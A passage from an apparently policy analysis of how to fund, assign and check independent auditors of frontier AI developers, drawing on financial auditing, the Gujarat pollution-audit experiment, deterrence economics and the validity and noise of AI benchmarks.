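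The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies, based on their market value, so it doesn't rely on auditors or taxpayers being willing to fund it. Accounting Today reported revenue of $376.1 million for a year in which the board reviewed over 880 audits. That is about $427,000 per audit reviewed, although the money also pays for writing standards and disciplining auditors. AISI has less than a quarter as much money in total, and the PCAOB only reviews audits that other firms have done.

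### What the reforms cost

A large listed company typically pays several million dollars a year for its audit, and some of the biggest American banks pay over $50 million. Section 404, the most disputed part of Sarbanes-Oxley, added to these bills. It requires managers to assess the company's *internal controls*, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud, and requires the auditor of a larger company to give its own opinion on them.

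The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, estimated in 2009 that companies subject to both requirements spent an average of $2.3 million a year on them, down from $2.9 million before regulators relaxed the rules in 2007. Much of this spending was on the companies' own staff time. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when a company lost its exemption from the auditor's part of the requirements.

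These figures give some idea of what Illinois has asked for, since its auditors must also assess internal controls. But accountants had a detailed standard for judging financial controls, and costs fell once regulators told them which controls mattered most. Illinois did not define "internal controls", so its first auditors will have to either work out what counts as a good control on a frontier model or check whatever controls the developer lists.

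### Did inspections make auditors better?

PCAOB inspectors normally check the auditor's working papers, rather than redo the audit, to see whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The firm's inspection report lists audits that fail this test in Part I.A. The accounts may still be correct, just as a model may be safe even if nobody tested it properly.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these failure rates for the largest firms:

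| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Small firms outside the global networks did worst, at 61% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*). Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rate for audits in general is probably lower. Even so, these rates are high for a field with settled rules, hundreds of thousands of trained people and two decades of inspections.

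The sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and people. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions the improvement because the combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8%, while the earlier trend pointed to 14% to 17%. The odds of a drop that large by chance are about 1 in 14,000. Over the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors found fewer faults or dropped more of them.

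Better evidence comes from a 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors that could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the comparison doesn't rely on the inspectors' own scores.

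In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found that financial reporting seemed to have improved since the Act, but the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak. Its direct costs were substantial and burdened small companies most, though they fell over time. They considered the research inconclusive on whether the Act had done more good than harm. So inspection probably helps, but the experience of financial auditing doesn't prove that an oversight board fixes the conflict of interest created when companies pay their own auditors.

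Inspection also does not reliably catch an auditor who simply believes the client. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, EY for three years did not ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held the reported funds, relying instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. The head of Germany's audit regulator lost his job after disclosing that he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY.

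An AI auditor who accepts a developer's own account of how well it elicited a model's abilities makes a mistake similar to EY's in its audits of Wirecard. EY could have checked Wirecard's reported cash by writing to a bank, but an AI auditor has no equally simple way to check the developer's account.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced the country's first system of third-party pollution audits in 1996 (J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*). Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it would not base strong penalties on them. Greenstone (2013) recounts that polluting plants even asked the High Court to abolish the audits, on the grounds that the regulator wasn't using them. (They lost.)

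In 2009 the regulator asked for researchers' help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe the two-year experiment that followed. It covered 473 plants, of which 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant had no say over the money.
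- They had independent technical staff return to a random sample of plants and repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors a bonus for accurate reports.

The repeat measurements showed that auditors under the old system had tended to report readings just under the legal limit, whatever the plants actually emitted. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of the plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but standard audits reported only 7% as doing so. The audits' *detection power*, the chance that an audit finds a real violation, was therefore at most about 12%. Across all pollutants, 29% of standard audits wrongly reported emissions as legal.

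Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the study, which would reduce the 29% to about 6%. Many of the auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

The regulator also used the better reports to enforce the law, and within six months the plants under the new system were polluting significantly less than the others. The average reduction was 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of it came from the worst polluters. Truthful audits mattered here because the regulator had the power to close a plant but had been reluctant to use it on evidence it didn't believe.

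The experiment can't show which change improved the audits, because the researchers made most of them together. The fixed fee may have helped simply because it was high enough to pay for real measurements, since plants under the old system had shopped for cheap audits. The old system was also so bad that almost any reform might have looked good. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings.

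Still, this is unusually strong evidence that the payment arrangement itself corrupts audits. In response, the regulator approved new rules in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015. They included random assignment of auditors, a fee set in advance, and rechecks by academic experts (3ie (2019)).

### How far the lesson carries over to AI

AI auditors have the same kind of incentive, and it is probably stronger because an auditor in a market with five clients has more to lose from offending one of them than an auditor in Gujarat did.

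The remedy is harder to apply to AI audits, because repeat checks work best when there is a definite quantity to measure. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre and a second team finds 300, the auditor has to explain the difference. But Singapore and Korea got very different scores for the same AI model on the same scenarios, and neither was cheating. A bonus for accuracy, like the one in Gujarat, would be hard to award fairly when nobody knows the correct score.

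An inspector could get around this by following the PCAOB's method and asking whether the AI auditor had enough evidence for its conclusion, without having to know whether the conclusion was true. The inspector could check whether the auditor kept raising the token budget until scores levelled off, and whether it tested the version without safeguards or took the developer's word for what that version could do. Evaluation software already records every prompt and answer, so a second team can examine an old run, whereas a pollution inspector can't go back and measure last year's smoke. But someone has to decide what counts as enough evidence, and accountants took decades to agree on that.

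Gujarat's auditors also had the skill and access they needed, and lacked only a reason to tell the truth. An honest AI auditor may still miss a dangerous ability after eight days with the model, and changing who pays would not prevent that.

The small number of clients makes auditors harder to keep independent but easier to oversee. With five developers and perhaps three qualified audit firms, random assignment doesn't keep auditors and developers apart for long, because each firm will soon have audited, hired from or applied to every developer. But an oversight body could examine the papers of all five audits every year, which the PCAOB can't do with thousands of listed companies.

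Appointing an auditor once a year, as in financial auditing, would also leave most changes to models and filters unexamined. A financial auditor examines a year that has already ended, so the figures don't change during the audit, but models and filters keep changing.

### Developers that hire their own evaluators

AI auditing currently looks more like accounting before 2002 than after it. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator that would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, more than ten times the earlier estimate for fairly deep audits of all five developers.

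Anthropic will fund the work directly. It acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it depends on Anthropic as both a supplier and a client. A harsh report could strain both relationships.

On the same day, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with no legal force. They want evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they evaluate, and to take no payment that depends on their findings. The first condition resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley ban on auditors selling other services, and Accenture does not seem to meet it.

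The White House accord that six AI companies signed later that month also calls for outside assessors, but Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define independence or say who is qualified. In her example, a developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them and still say it had kept its promise. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who can be an assessor would suit her business. But her example is close to what Andersen did at Enron, where it did internal audit work as well as the outside audit.

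Developers can also influence evaluators by offering or withholding access, which METR needs to do its work even though it takes no payment from frontier developers. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's more detailed independence standard can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation. He also criticizes the standard's employment check for missing recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines a developer offering an evaluator a job at four times their current salary halfway through the evaluation. This is a realistic worry, given the pay gap between developers and everyone else. Sarbanes-Oxley deals with a version of this problem by making an audit firm wait a year before auditing a company whose top finance executives came from the firm's own audit team.

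### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit and oversee AI auditors under minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. Those developers could then no longer pick a lenient firm or drop an auditor for writing a critical report.

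| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audits since 2002 | Independent directors of the company | The company | PCAOB inspectors |
| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | Central pool | Independent staff, who repeated a sample of measurements |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The Attorney General can read the report |
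| Anthropic and Accenture | The developer | The developer | No agreed standard yet |
| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |

The scheme's main weakness is that joining would be voluntary. Plants in Gujarat couldn't choose their audit system, but a developer that expected a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse or leave after the first one. The clearinghouse would then depend on pleasing developers for its income, which is the same pressure its auditors had escaped. A voluntary scheme might survive if large customers or insurers insisted on its audits, but the developers that most need checking would still be the most likely to opt out.

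A compulsory levy would solve this without costing much more than letting developers hire their own auditors. At the top estimate of $3.7 million for a fairly deep audit of one company, five audits would cost $18.5 million. Having a second team repeat one of them, chosen at random, would bring the total to $22.2 million. Each of the five developers would then pay about $4.4 million instead of $3.7 million, before the clearinghouse's own running costs. Repeat audits are not among the proposal's four main recommendations, although government oversight could include them. Given the Gujarat evidence, they are probably worth the extra 20%.

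The proposal's case for private auditors rests partly on the view that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Paying by levy protects a clearinghouse from the companies, but direct government oversight would expose it to the same danger as those agencies. The SEC was able to replace nearly the whole PCAOB board, and a White House that disliked an auditor's findings might put pressure on the body that accredits and assigns auditors.

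Under California's AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators and large developers would have to take part. That makes it a closer match to Gujarat on the most important feature, at least if California can find enough evaluators to assign.

### Gifts of credits and access

Developers could also contribute to public bodies directly. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

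The lab will be an independent nonprofit that uses AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The plan does not fund testing of the companies' models. A conflict of interest is less serious in this work because OpenAI has no obvious reason to want a worse vaccine. A conflict could still arise if the lab's research showed that a donor's model had made an attack easier, since the two companies may supply up to two-thirds of the lab's resources.

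The same arrangement would work badly for a body like AISI. Credits cover only computing, and a government tester spends far more on staff than on computing. A credit also costs the developer less than its face value, and the tester can spend it only on that developer's models. Access and engineering help would be much more useful, but they are the easiest things for a company to withdraw.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the riskiest models are expected to give outside evaluators free access for testing (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026)). This is somewhat better, because evaluators don't have to ask for credits as a favor. But the developer still generally chooses which evaluators to invite, so one that has written a critical report may not be invited back.

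## Can rare random audits and large fines deter violations?

An honest audit changes what a developer does only if the developer would lose more from a bad report than it gains by breaking the rule. If that loss is large enough, an agency that can't afford to audit every release could leave most of them unaudited and still deter violations, because no developer would know which releases it would pick.

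### When breaking a rule pays

The standard analysis is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of an article from 1968. Gary Becker, an economist, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money on something else. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a violation doesn't pay if

audit rate × detection power × fine > gain from the violation

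The audit rate is the share of releases that the agency audits. Suppose the agency audits half of them and finds 80% of the violations in those it audits. A violator then has a 40% chance of paying the fine. A $100 million fine therefore costs a violator $40 million on average, which is more than a gain of $30 million but less than a gain of $50 million.

The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine, so the agency can audit half as often without weakening deterrence if the legislature doubles the fine. Audits use up staff and computing, while a fine only moves money from the company to the government. In theory, the cheapest policy is therefore to audit hardly anyone and fine violators enormously. Becker thought this trade-off might explain why Britain and America punished criminals so severely in the 18th and 19th centuries, when the chance of catching them was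 low. He also suggested that sentences may have become milder because policing improved, since better detection reduces the need for harsh punishment in his model.

Becker also discussed the common view among judges that the chance of conviction deters people more than the size of the punishment. In his model, this is true only of people who like risk. A developer that stakes billions of dollars on uncertain research may like risk. If so, more frequent audits would deter it better than an equivalent increase in the fine.

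### A worked example

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion can gain $500 million by releasing a model without the tests and safeguards it promised. The fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, and an audit has a 70% chance of detecting the violation. If the agency audits the release, the developer's expected fine is 0.7 × $1.2 billion, or $840 million. To offset the $500 million gain, the agency has to audit about 60% of releases ($500 million ÷ $840 million). With 32 such releases a year, it would need about 19 audits, which would cost $38 million at $2 million each.

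All these figures are assumptions, though $2 million is within the earlier estimate for a fairly deep audit. An audit rate of 60% is not rare, and $38 million is more than twice what CAISI had in fiscal 2026. If the agency audited one release in ten, it would need a fine of $7.1 billion, or 18% of turnover, to deter the same violation. If it did only one audit a year, it would need a fine of $22.9 billion, more than half of turnover.

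The yearly bill for deterring violations is

cost = releases × price per audit × gain ÷ (detection power × fine)

If the price of an audit falls to $1 million, the 19 audits cost $19 million. If the gain from cheating falls to $250 million instead, the agency needs half as many audits and also pays $19 million. Cheaper audits and a smaller gain from cheating are therefore perfect substitutes in this example, which suggests that cheaper audits are not the only way to make a rule credible.

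The result changes if the cheaper audit also has less power to detect violations. With a detection power of 35%, a developer expects to lose only $420 million even if the agency audits every release, so the $500 million violation would still be profitable even if the tests were free. With this gain and this fine, an audit needs a detection power of at least 42% to deter the violation.

Two weak tests together may deter violations when one alone would not, as long as they miss different violations. If two tests each have a detection power of 0.35 and their misses are independent, their combined power is 0.58, and the agency needs to audit 72% of releases. But two tests that use the same poor scaffold will tend to miss the same violations, so the second would add little.

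The probability that an AI audit detects a violation is unknown, and it could be well below 0.7 if the tests don't measure what the rule covers. Pollution audits in Gujarat found at most 12% of violations when the plants paid the auditors. If AI audits were that weak, a fine would have to be more than eight times the gain from a violation to deter it, even if the agency audited everyone.

### Cheaper compliance and earlier release

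Making compliance cheaper may also reduce the gain from cheating less than one would hope, because the developer gains from releasing the model sooner as well as from saving money on tests and safeguards.

Suppose the $500 million gain is $50 million in savings plus $450 million from selling the model six weeks early, at $75 million a week. If better tools make compliance free but it still takes six weeks, the gain falls only to $450 million. The agency still has to audit 54% of releases, and its bill falls from $38 million to $34 million. If compliance still costs $50 million but takes three weeks, the gain falls to $275 million and the agency's bill to $21 million.

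Tools that speed up compliance could therefore help enforcement much more than tools that only make it cheaper. Neither kind of tool helps much when a rule forbids release until a safeguard works and nobody yet knows how to build one. A developer that breaks such a rule may gain many months of sales.

### How large the fines are

The fine in the example is the EU's maximum, and American states have set far lower limits. California allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). Illinois has the same limits as New York, according to Levi and colleagues.

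The table shows the largest gain each fine could deter if the agency audited every release with a detection power of 0.7:

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Largest gain it could deter |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | $840 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $700,000 |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | $700,000, then $2.1 million |
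| New York, before amendment | $10 million, then $30 million | $7 million, then $21 million |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024), $500 million of training | $50 million, then $150 million | $35 million, then $105 million |

Even an agency that audits every release needs a fine of at least $714 million to deter a $500 million violation. Under SB 53, a court would have to find more than 700 separate violations to impose a fine that large.

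Lawmakers chose these low limits deliberately. California reduced its maximum from $10 million while the bill was under discussion, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York also cut its fines by a factor of ten (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing involved for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). Even those fines would have been too small to deter the violation in the example.

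In Illinois, the fine can be smaller than the cost of the audit. A developer that does not get the required audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, while the audit in the example costs $2 million. Officials would easily notice the missing report, but the developer could still save money by skipping the audit.

Developers can lose more than the fine, of course. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the condition for compliance as

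cost of complying < chance of detection × (penalty + other losses)

Suppose a public finding that a developer lied about safety costs it 2% of a year's sales, or $800 million. Then even California's $1 million fine is enough to deter violations if the Attorney General audits about 89% of releases. The state laws thus depend almost entirely on customers, investors and perhaps other lawsuits to punish violators. This may work for a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but there is little evidence of how much business a developer would lose after such a finding.

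An order to correct the violation can also be expensive. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether an AI company has removed certain data's influence from its model, and counts both the fine and the performance the model loses when the company has to remove the data properly. Withdrawing a model from the market, which the EU has the power to do, could cost a developer far more. If withdrawal costs $100 million a week for ten weeks, the developer's total loss rises from $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion, and the agency can deter the violation by auditing 32% of releases, for $21 million.

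A developer might refuse to cooperate in order to lower the chance of detection. Wilson Sonsini points out that failing to give the AI Office required access to a model can itself lead to a fine. Without such a rule, the worst violators would have the most to gain from keeping auditors out.

### Why the audits should be random

If an agency audits every developer that reports a high risk and nobody else, developers will learn to report a slightly lower risk. In a 1989 model of taxation by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, the best policy under very general conditions is to audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers whose reports turn out to be true.

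A reward has the same effect as a larger fine. An honest developer receives it whenever the agency audits the release, while a violator receives it only if the audit misses the violation. A violation therefore doesn't pay if

audit rate × detection power × (fine + reward) > gain from the violation

The agency could, for example, waive part of a developer's yearly levy after a clean audit. A $5 million rebate hardly matters next to a $1.2 billion fine, but it exceeds the maximum fine for a single violation under any of the three state laws.

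The agency should use a separate random draw to decide whether to audit each release. If it planned 19 audits a year and finished them by October, every developer would know it could break the rules in November without being audited. With separate draws, the number of audits will usually range from about 14 to 24 a year, so the agency needs a reserve that can bring its budget to $48 million.

The authority also has to keep auditing when it finds nothing. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, explains that once the threat of an audit has made people report truthfully, the authority no longer has a reason to pay for the audit. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether it is carrying out random audits. An AI agency with a hiring freeze would be under great pressure to skip some audits.

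Economists study this problem with an *inspection game*, in which the agency decides afresh each time whether an audit is worth its price. If nearly everyone complies, the agency stops auditing, and some developers start to cheat. Once enough of them cheat, auditing becomes worthwhile again. The two sides settle where

share of releases in violation = price of an audit ÷ (detection power × value to the agency of catching a violation)

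A larger fine lets the agency audit less often but doesn't change the violation rate, because the fine isn't in this formula. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to AI models that check other models, calls this the "paradox of penalties".

Suppose that catching a violation is worth $30 million to the agency. The next table compares an agency that commits itself to an audit rate in advance with one that decides case by case:

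| Change to the worked example | Yearly cost of deterrence, with commitment | Releases in violation, deciding case by case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $38 million | 9.5% |
| Price of an audit halves | $19 million | 4.8% |
| Gain from the violation halves | $19 million | 9.5% |
| Fine doubles | $19 million | 9.5% |
| Detection power halves | Deterrence fails | 100% |

For the agency that decides case by case whether to audit, cheaper checking halves the number of violations, while cheaper compliance only reduces the number of audits. This seems to be the best theoretical reason to prefer cheaper checking. It isn't conclusive, because later researchers have debated whether the paradox holds when the same parties meet repeatedly or when there are more than two of them, and AI regulation involves both. A legislature could also avoid the problem by requiring the agency to audit a fixed share of releases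 on average and to select them by public random draw.

### What happened when authorities checked more

In an experiment with over 40,000 taxpayers, the Danish tax authority tested whether audits change behavior (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*). It thoroughly audited a random half of the taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

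People who had been through an audit later reported substantially more of the income that only they could report. The letters also had a significant effect, which was larger when they stated a higher chance of an audit. This fits Becker's condition and suggests that an AI agency should announce its audit rate, since doing so costs almost nothing.

However, third-party reporting did more than audits to make Danes declare their income. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties such as employers reported to the tax authority, and 37% for income that taxpayers reported themselves. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate was about 2%. Regulators get most of their information about a frontier model from its developer, so their position is closer to that of a tax authority relying on self-reported income. Independent records,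 such as a cloud company's figures for the computing used in a training run, might therefore improve compliance more than extra audits would.

More frequent inspections only slightly increased plants' compliance in Gujarat. In an experiment separate from the one on auditors' pay, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the same title.

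An earlier version of the study by Duflo and colleagues helps explain why. It found that these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but the effect on more serious outcomes was weaker. If a citation costs a plant very little, doubling the chance of getting one barely changes the plant's expected loss. AI audits under the state laws could have the same problem.

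The regulator also had some idea of which plants polluted most. When it chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information about the plants was poor.

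*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) finds that the best use of a limited number of audits includes random audits aimed at particular groups. This is evidence against treating every release alike, but it doesn't rule out choosing audits at random. An AI agency could give every release some chance of an audit and raise that chance for a developer with a recent incident or an unusually reassuring safety report.

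Predictable checks also have the weakness that firms can comply only when they expect to be checked. Some American air-pollution monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. In 2021 the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors was dirtier on days when they were off. A developer that knows the date of its yearly audit could similarly tighten its filters for the audit and relax them afterwards. To catch this, the agency would have to make some unannounced checks after release.

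There are far more taxpayers and factories than AI developers. Tax authorities and factory regulators can learn from thousands of results which checks work, and no single taxpayer matters much to the economy. An AI agency will have only a few dozen releases a year to learn from, made by companies that the government itself may depend on.

### Repeat violations, wrong verdicts and disasters

With so few developers, it matters how the law counts violations. Suppose one company skips its promised tests on four releases a year and gains $500 million from each. If the Commission counts all four as a single violation, it can fine the company at most $1.2 billion for conduct that earned $2 billion. Even the certainty of being caught would not deter the company unless the Commission fined it separately for each release or withdrew the models.

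Random audits are more likely to find a violation the longer it continues. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any control it inspects. The auditor therefore has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one year and a 69% chance over three years. Repeated audits help catch a lasting practice, such as failing to keep test records. They help less with a single rushed release, because the developer may replace the model within months.

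Courts may also hesitate to impose the largest fines. Becker recognized that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, which would make an extreme fine less effective than a moderate one. In the worked example, violations are profitable if the average fine is less than 60% of the maximum, even if the agency audits every release. Fines also deter less when they are delayed. If a developer discounts future money by 10% a year, a $1.2 billion fine paid three years after the violation is equivalent to paying about $900 million immediately. The agency then has to audit 79% of releases instead of 60% to deter violations.

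One good reason for hesitation is that audits can wrongly accuse honest developers. If they do, the condition becomes

audit rate × (detection power − false-alarm rate) × fine > gain from the violation

False alarms weaken deterrence because a developer that may be fined even if it complies has less to gain from complying. If 5% of audits of compliant developers wrongly find a violation, the agency has to audit 64% of releases to deter violations. Even if every developer complies, the agency will impose about one wrongful $1.2 billion fine a year.

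An agency could require a second, independent audit to confirm a violation before it fines anyone. If the two audits' errors are unrelated, this reduces wrongful fines to about one every 15 years. But the agency can then fine a real violation only if both audits find it, which lowers detection power to 0.49, so it has to audit about 85% of releases. Its costs rise to roughly $57 million, including the repeat audits. This seems a reasonable price for avoiding a wrongful billion-dollar fine, though it makes relying on rare audits even less feasible.

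SB 53's good-faith exemption protects honest developers in a different way, but it makes checking more expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that the state needs more information to enforce a rule based on fault than one that punishes every harmful act.

Fines work least well for the disasters that frontier laws are mainly meant to prevent. When detection is certain, the ideal fine in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis equals the harm, so a company breaks the rule only if it gains more than everyone else loses. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. A developer that gains $3 billion from the release will go ahead despite a certain fine of $1.2 billion, even though the expected harm is more than three times its gain. Raising the fine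 to $100 billion wouldn't help much if the company would go bankrupt long before paying it. Prison for executives could strengthen deterrence, but the penalty clauses in the three state laws provide only for civil fines.

A fine also can't bring back people who have died or retrieve a stolen model. When a mistake may be irreversible, the agency has a strong reason to audit every release before launch. In the worked example, this costs $64 million a year, only $26 million more than random audits. The extra spending pays for itself if the 13 releases that random audits would miss have at least a 3% combined chance of causing a billion-dollar disaster that an audit would have prevented. To prevent the disaster, the agency also needs the power to block the release of a model that fails its audit.

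## Do the tests measure what the rules care about?

Before an agency blocks a model, it has to know that the model is dangerous. A test can be cheap, honestly run and thorough without showing this. *Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what the rule is about. Critics of test-based rules can argue that if no available test separates dangerous models from safe ones, making tests cheaper doesn't help.

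False alarms weaken deterrence, and enough of them remove it. If a test flags 30% of the models that could help someone build a biological weapon and 30% of the models that couldn't, a developer can expect the same fine whether or not it obeys. Raising the fine or making the test free wouldn't change that. The test could even do harm, because a developer whose dangerous model passed would have a certificate to show its customers.

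### Test tasks and real harm

Most published tests are weak on validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but experts disagree about nearly half of those definitions, including that of "harmlessness", which matters to regulators. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

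A test can mislead even when it contains no mistakes. In one of the review's examples, some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on the exam may still fail when the numbers are larger.

The reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper. These were also academic benchmarks, and the private tests AISI writes may well be better. But the shared library of evaluations that many institutes use consists mostly of public benchmarks, so an agency that relies on it will inherit their faults.

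A model's score on a biology test can be a poor measure of the harm a rule is meant to prevent. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), expert virologists correctly answered 22% of difficult laboratory questions, and OpenAI's o3 answered 44%. That summer, other researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks either with access to AI models or with only the internet. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of one person.

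The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Newer models may help more. Still, a regulator who had seen only the question test results would have expected a much larger effect.

This problem extends beyond biology. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article from the OECD's AI policy site, cites a warning in the International AI Safety Report 2026, by more than a hundred experts, that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. CDT adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system once they have it. Hacking tests have less of this problem, because breaking into a practice network is much like breaking into a real one, at least one that nobody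 is defending.

Test scores are a worse guide to real use when the questions have leaked. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which models may already have seen in training. Keeping some test tasks secret would help. But according to Hugging Face, of 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined in 2024, 7 had no secret tasks and another 5 held back the wrong kind.

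### Faulty scoring and noise

Even a realistic task gives misleading results if the scoring is wrong. On a benchmark of airline customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. The scoring program compared the airline's database at the end of each task with the correct final state. In some tasks, the agent was supposed to refuse the customer's request and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed.

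This makes other scores on the benchmark hard to interpret. If an agent scores 50% and its passes include the 38 tasks in every 100 that an idle agent would pass, it solved only 12 of the other 62, or 19%. A regulator who took the score to mean that the agent succeeds half the time would greatly overestimate its ability.

Errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. Hugging Face reports that faults in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks. On failed tasks, agents broke the benchmark's explicit instructions in their final answers more than 60% of the time. Some of these agents may have had the ability being tested but lost the point because they presented the answer badly.

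Chance adds further uncertainty. If a test has *n* independent tasks and a model's true success rate is *p*, then

typical sampling error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

On a 50-task test, a model with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between 36% and 64%, because the standard error is about 7 percentage points. If a law set the threshold at 50%, the agency couldn't tell a model just below it from one well above it. Narrowing the range to about 5 points either way takes 400 tasks. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of benchmark papers.

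### Thresholds in hours

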